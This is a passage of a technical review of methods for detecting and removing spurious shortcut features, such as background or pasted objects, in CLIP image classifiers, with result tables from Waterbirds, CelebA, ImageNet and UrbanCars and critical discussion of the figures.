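In a linear classifier, adding a small multiple ε of t(c) to an image embedding changes the score of class k by ε times w_k · t(c). So the score s measures how much the phrase would help class k compared with the class it helps least. With two classes, this is the phrase's effect on the decision, apart from rescaling. BEE therefore comes closer to measuring what the model uses than a count of concepts does, but it assumes that a real object in a photograph moves the image embedding in the direction of t(c).

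Păduraru and colleagues describe BEE as tracking how the weights drift, but the formula contains only the final weights. "Water" scored 0.106 for waterbirds, but we can't tell from the score how much of that came from training and how much was already in the embedding of the word "waterbird". The comparison with the lowest class is also lenient when there are 1,000 classes, because a phrase can score highly for many of them.

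Some high-scoring phrases are odd. The top phrase for ballpoint pens is "wearing a pilot", probably because Pilot is a brand of pen. The list for coffeemakers includes "kettle kettle kettle", and the list for bald eagles includes "osprey", another bird of prey. These phrases look more like associations in the text encoder than features of the photographs.

Păduraru and colleagues compared BEE with B2T, SpLiCE and Lg, which uses a language model to propose concepts from captions. They put the concept names each method produced into zero-shot prompts such as "a photo of a landbird in the forest" and measured worst-group accuracy.

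| Source of the names | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| No names | 35.2 | 72.8 |
| B2T | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| SpLiCE | 48.1 | 67.2 |
| Lg | 46.1 | 50.6 |
| BEE | 50.3 | 73.1 |

BEE's names did best, but only slightly better than B2T's. The test also shows which names make good prompts for the zero-shot classifier, whereas BEE's names came from a classifier trained on labels.

In a second, more informative comparison, Păduraru and colleagues removed the minority groups from the training data, so that in Waterbirds every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They then trained linear probes with a penalty that kept all the classes' weights equally similar to each named phrase. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 43.2% without the penalty, 46.6% with random phrases that had passed the filter, 50.4% with Lg's phrases and 57.9% with BEE's. Random phrases therefore account for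 only about 3 of the 15 points gained with BEE's phrases. On CelebA, BEE's phrases raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%.

### A peafowl among firemen

Păduraru and colleagues tested directly whether a named feature changes the predictions of a linear classifier trained on CLIP ViT-L/14 embeddings of ImageNet. They chose three phrases that BEE had linked to a class and, for each phrase, used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to draw an animal from a different class with and without the named feature. They generated 1,000 images per prompt and checked by hand that the images matched the prompts.

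| Animal | Added feature | Animal recognised (%) | Class linked to the feature predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100 → 5.3 | Fire truck: 0 → 93.4 |
| Bernese Mountain Dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8 → 10.6 | American lobster: 0 → 37.2 |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5 → 0.9 | Crossword: 0 → 36.6 |

But the prompts changed more than the named feature. "A photo of a peafowl" can produce an image filled by the bird, whereas "firemen and a peafowl" adds people, probably changes the setting and leaves less room for the bird. The newspaper prompt also adds a chair and puts the dog in the man's lap. A useful control would have been a peafowl with people in other jobs, such as gardeners.

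The classifier's mistakes partly make up for the missing control. If it had overlooked a smaller bird, its answers would probably have been spread over many classes, but nearly all of them were "fire truck". The dog results are less clear because the classifier gave neither the right breed nor the linked class for 52% of the pictures with shrimp and 63% of those with a newspaper. Other objects or a more crowded scene may have caused many of those errors.

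The peafowl was recognisable, since some other ImageNet classifiers still identified it in over 99% of the same images, though a standard ResNet-50 did so in 30%. The size of the effect also depends on the pictures. In a smaller test with 40 images from ChatGPT-4o, adding a firefighter lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%, and the model labelled every misclassified image "fire truck". Păduraru and colleagues report the same result with real news photographs but don't say how many they used.

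These results are good evidence that firemen push this classifier toward "fire truck", but the 95-point drop is specific to one set of generated images. Three hand-picked examples can't show how many of BEE's other names would pass the same test. All the classifiers in the comparison were trained on ImageNet, so zero-shot CLIP might not make the same mistake.

Editing text is a cleaner test because only the added phrase changes. Păduraru and colleagues also trained a classifier on doctors' notes about chest X-rays, and BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to notes that reported no disease. Adding that phrase to every note raised accuracy on healthy cases by 2.1 percentage points and lowered accuracy on diseased cases by 2.2 points. The effect is much smaller than in the pictures.

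### Which parts of the model use the background

One can also intervene inside the image encoder. A vision transformer's image embedding is a sum of vectors from different parts of the network, many of which are attention heads, units that each gather information from across the image. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) use this fact to calculate each head's contribution to the waterbird and landbird scores.

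Their method, Locate-Then-Correct, considers only images with a mismatched background, such as landbirds on water. It compares the attention heads that contribute most when the classifier gets these images wrong with those that contribute most when it gets them right. Presumably, heads that matter more in wrong answers carry the shortcut, and heads that matter more in right answers carry information about the bird. The method replaces each shortcut head's output with its average over the dataset, so the output no longer varies between images. It then strengthens the bird heads along text directions that a language model suggests, much as RoboShot does for the whole embedding.

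| Treatment, ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| Averaging the shortcut heads | 51.8 |
| Strengthening the bird heads | 72.9 |
| Both | 74.6 |
| Both, on random heads | 15.2 |

The control with random heads shows that the choice of heads matters a great deal. But most of the gain from 44.5% to 74.6% came from strengthening the bird heads, so the gain does not measure how much the classifier relied on the background.

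Yeo and colleagues also found that encoding the background and using it are partly separate in CLIP. The heads that help it recognise the background differed from the shortcut heads, which were behind the wrong bird predictions. Averaging the background heads greatly reduced CLIP's ability to recognise the background, while averaging the shortcut heads reduced it much less. A model can therefore retain information about the background after its effect on the bird classes has weakened. For gender and occupation, by contrast, the same heads encoded gender and used it to predict occupation.

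This evidence doesn't depend on how well a phrase describes the background. But someone must already suspect the background, because the method requires identifying the mismatched images. With ViT-L/14, CLIP's predictions worked about as well as true labels (75.5% against 74.6%).

In the same study, RoboShot, which uses features named by a language model, did badly when gender was the bias. With ViT-B/16, it raised the average accuracy gap between men and women across occupations from 16.3 to 18.3 points. Calibrated projection, for which a person names gender, lowered the gap to 10.2 points. Yeo and colleagues suggest that safeguards may stop the language model from naming gender as a source of bias.

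### Two known shortcuts in UrbanCars

The UrbanCars dataset lets researchers separate the effect of a wrong name from that of a poor removal method. Its classes are urban and country cars, and it has two shortcuts, the background and an object pasted in beside the car. In the training images, most urban cars appear in a city and next to an object such as a fire hydrant, and most country cars appear in the countryside and next to an object such as a cow. A language model can guess the backgrounds from the class names, but it is unlikely to guess the objects.

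Mertia and colleagues first ran RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini the usual way, with names from a language model. They then gave PRISM and PRISM-mini prompts that correctly named both the background and the object. PRISM received full descriptions, such as a country car at a city intersection with a cow on the sidewalk, and PRISM-mini received only the names.

The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) with CLIP ViT-L/14, counting only groups where both shortcuts point to the wrong class. One column is for classification by cosine similarity to the class prompts, the other for a linear classifier trained on the labelled images after treatment.

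| Treatment | Class prompts | Trained linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 38.7 |
| RoboShot | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| PRISM-mini | 6.5 | 11.3 |
| PRISM-mini, correct names | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| PRISM | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, correct names | 30.7 | 17.7 |
| FairerCLIP | 58.1 | 8.1 |
| SEM, paraphrases | 61.3 | 38.7 |

The percentages are consistent with groups of 62 images, so each image accounts for 1.6 points. The linear result for SEM equals the untreated result because SEM edits only the class prompts.

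With trained classifiers, every method that took its names from a language model had much lower worst-group accuracy than the untreated classifier. Overall accuracy also fell, to 61.5% with PRISM for instance, so gains in some groups did not offset losses in others. Using correct names raised worst-group accuracy by 14.5 points for PRISM and 9.7 for PRISM-mini, but both remained well below the untreated classifier, so wrong names explain only part of the loss.

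Mertia and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from overlap between the two shortcuts. They computed a text direction for each shortcut, excluding the part that both share with the class, and found a cosine similarity of 0.58 between the two directions. They think removing one direction leaves part of the other, which the classifier then relies on.

The overlap is a weak explanation, at least for PRISM-mini. If two directions have a cosine of 0.58, removing one shortens the other to 81% of its length, which should help a little. Removing both together deletes them completely because the projection corrects for any overlap. The part of each shortcut that the phrases fail to capture in images could remain.

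Another likely cause is that the class phrase "urban car" shares a word and much of its meaning with the shortcut phrases "urban background" and "urban object", so removing the shortcuts probably removes evidence about the car too. Mertia and colleagues also mention this possibility. Removing directions computed from labelled images of the backgrounds and objects would help show whether the problem is the phrases or the removal.

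### Which result to compare with

PRISM with correct names scores 21 points lower than the untreated linear classifier but almost 31 points higher than the untreated zero-shot classifier. The zero-shot comparison is the relevant one for a user with no labelled images, because the linear classifier isn't available to them.

The linear test is also demanding because its classifier learns from the biased training set and can pick up any trace of the shortcuts that removal leaves behind. PRISM's loss uses only text and does nothing to prevent this. The test shows that PRISM prepares embeddings poorly for training on such data, but it does not measure whether PRISM improves zero-shot predictions.

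But the untreated zero-shot classifier is a weak reference too, because it is right on 50% of the images, which is chance for two equally common classes. The reported numbers don't show whether it follows the shortcuts or gives nearly every car the same label. In the second case, moving the threshold alone would raise worst-group accuracy from zero. Even with correct names, PRISM's overall accuracy is only 59.5%.

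Debiasing did worse than no treatment for RoboShot, PRISM and PRISM-mini, and for FairerCLIP when a linear classifier followed it, but not for every text-based method. FairerCLIP, for which a person names the attribute, reached 58.1% with class prompts, and SEM, which names no attribute, reached 61.3%. Both beat the untreated linear classifier's 38.7%.

### Similar image pairs instead of phrases

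Mertia and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require naming the shortcut. It searches for pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar embeddings. An urban car and a country car, each in a field beside a cow, are likely to form such a pair because the images differ only in the car.

In UrbanCars, the encoder responds almost as strongly to the background as to the class. Two images with the same class and background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584. Among all 16 million pairs of images from different classes, 18.1% share at least one shortcut and 0.9% share both. Among the 986 most similar of these pairs, which the method selects, 94.8% share at least one shortcut and 47.6% share both.

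The method then learns a matrix that changes the image embeddings. Let s be the similarity of a pair after the change. The loss is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{\text{different class,}\\ \text{very similar}}}\max(0,\; s-m_1)\;+\;\operatorname*{mean}_{\substack{\text{same class,}\\ \text{dissimilar}}}\max(0,\; m_2-s)$$

The left-hand term pushes the selected pairs apart until their similarity falls to m₁. The right-hand term pulls dissimilar images of the same class together until their similarity reaches m₂. PRISM's loss does much the same; the main difference is that it uses written scenes, while this loss uses real images with class labels.

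Mertia and colleagues' results table gives the same worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, 81.18%, for both the class prompts and the linear classifier. For the linear classifier, this number is consistent with the other details reported. It is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.93, which fits 50, 50 and 51 correct images out of 62, and a separate single run in the supplement gives 83.87%.

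The result for class prompts is doubtful. The table gives an average of 81.18% and a standard deviation of 2.28, but no three whole numbers of images out of 62 produce both, so one of the two is probably a misprint. A single run in the supplement gives only 66.13%, which would still be three images better than SEM. The figure 81.18% appears a third time as the untreated linear classifier's overall accuracy, where the supplement has 83.87%. The supplement's figure is probably right, since it equals 416 of 496 test images, while 81.18% does not correspond to a whole number of images.

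Even so, the linear classifier gained 42 points over no treatment on UrbanCars, compared with 6.3 points on Waterbirds (from 73.7% to 80.0%). A better encoder might also provide much of the UrbanCars gain. A linear classifier on untreated embeddings from DINOv3, a model trained without text, reached 80.7%, and the method raised this only to 83.9%.

Like B2T, the method depends on counterexamples in the training set, because two images from different classes can share a shortcut only if one of them goes against the usual correlation. Two images may also look alike because the cars themselves are similar, and the method cannot tell these pairs from pairs that share a shortcut. It doesn't name the shortcuts, so users have to look through the pairs to find out what the classifier relied on.
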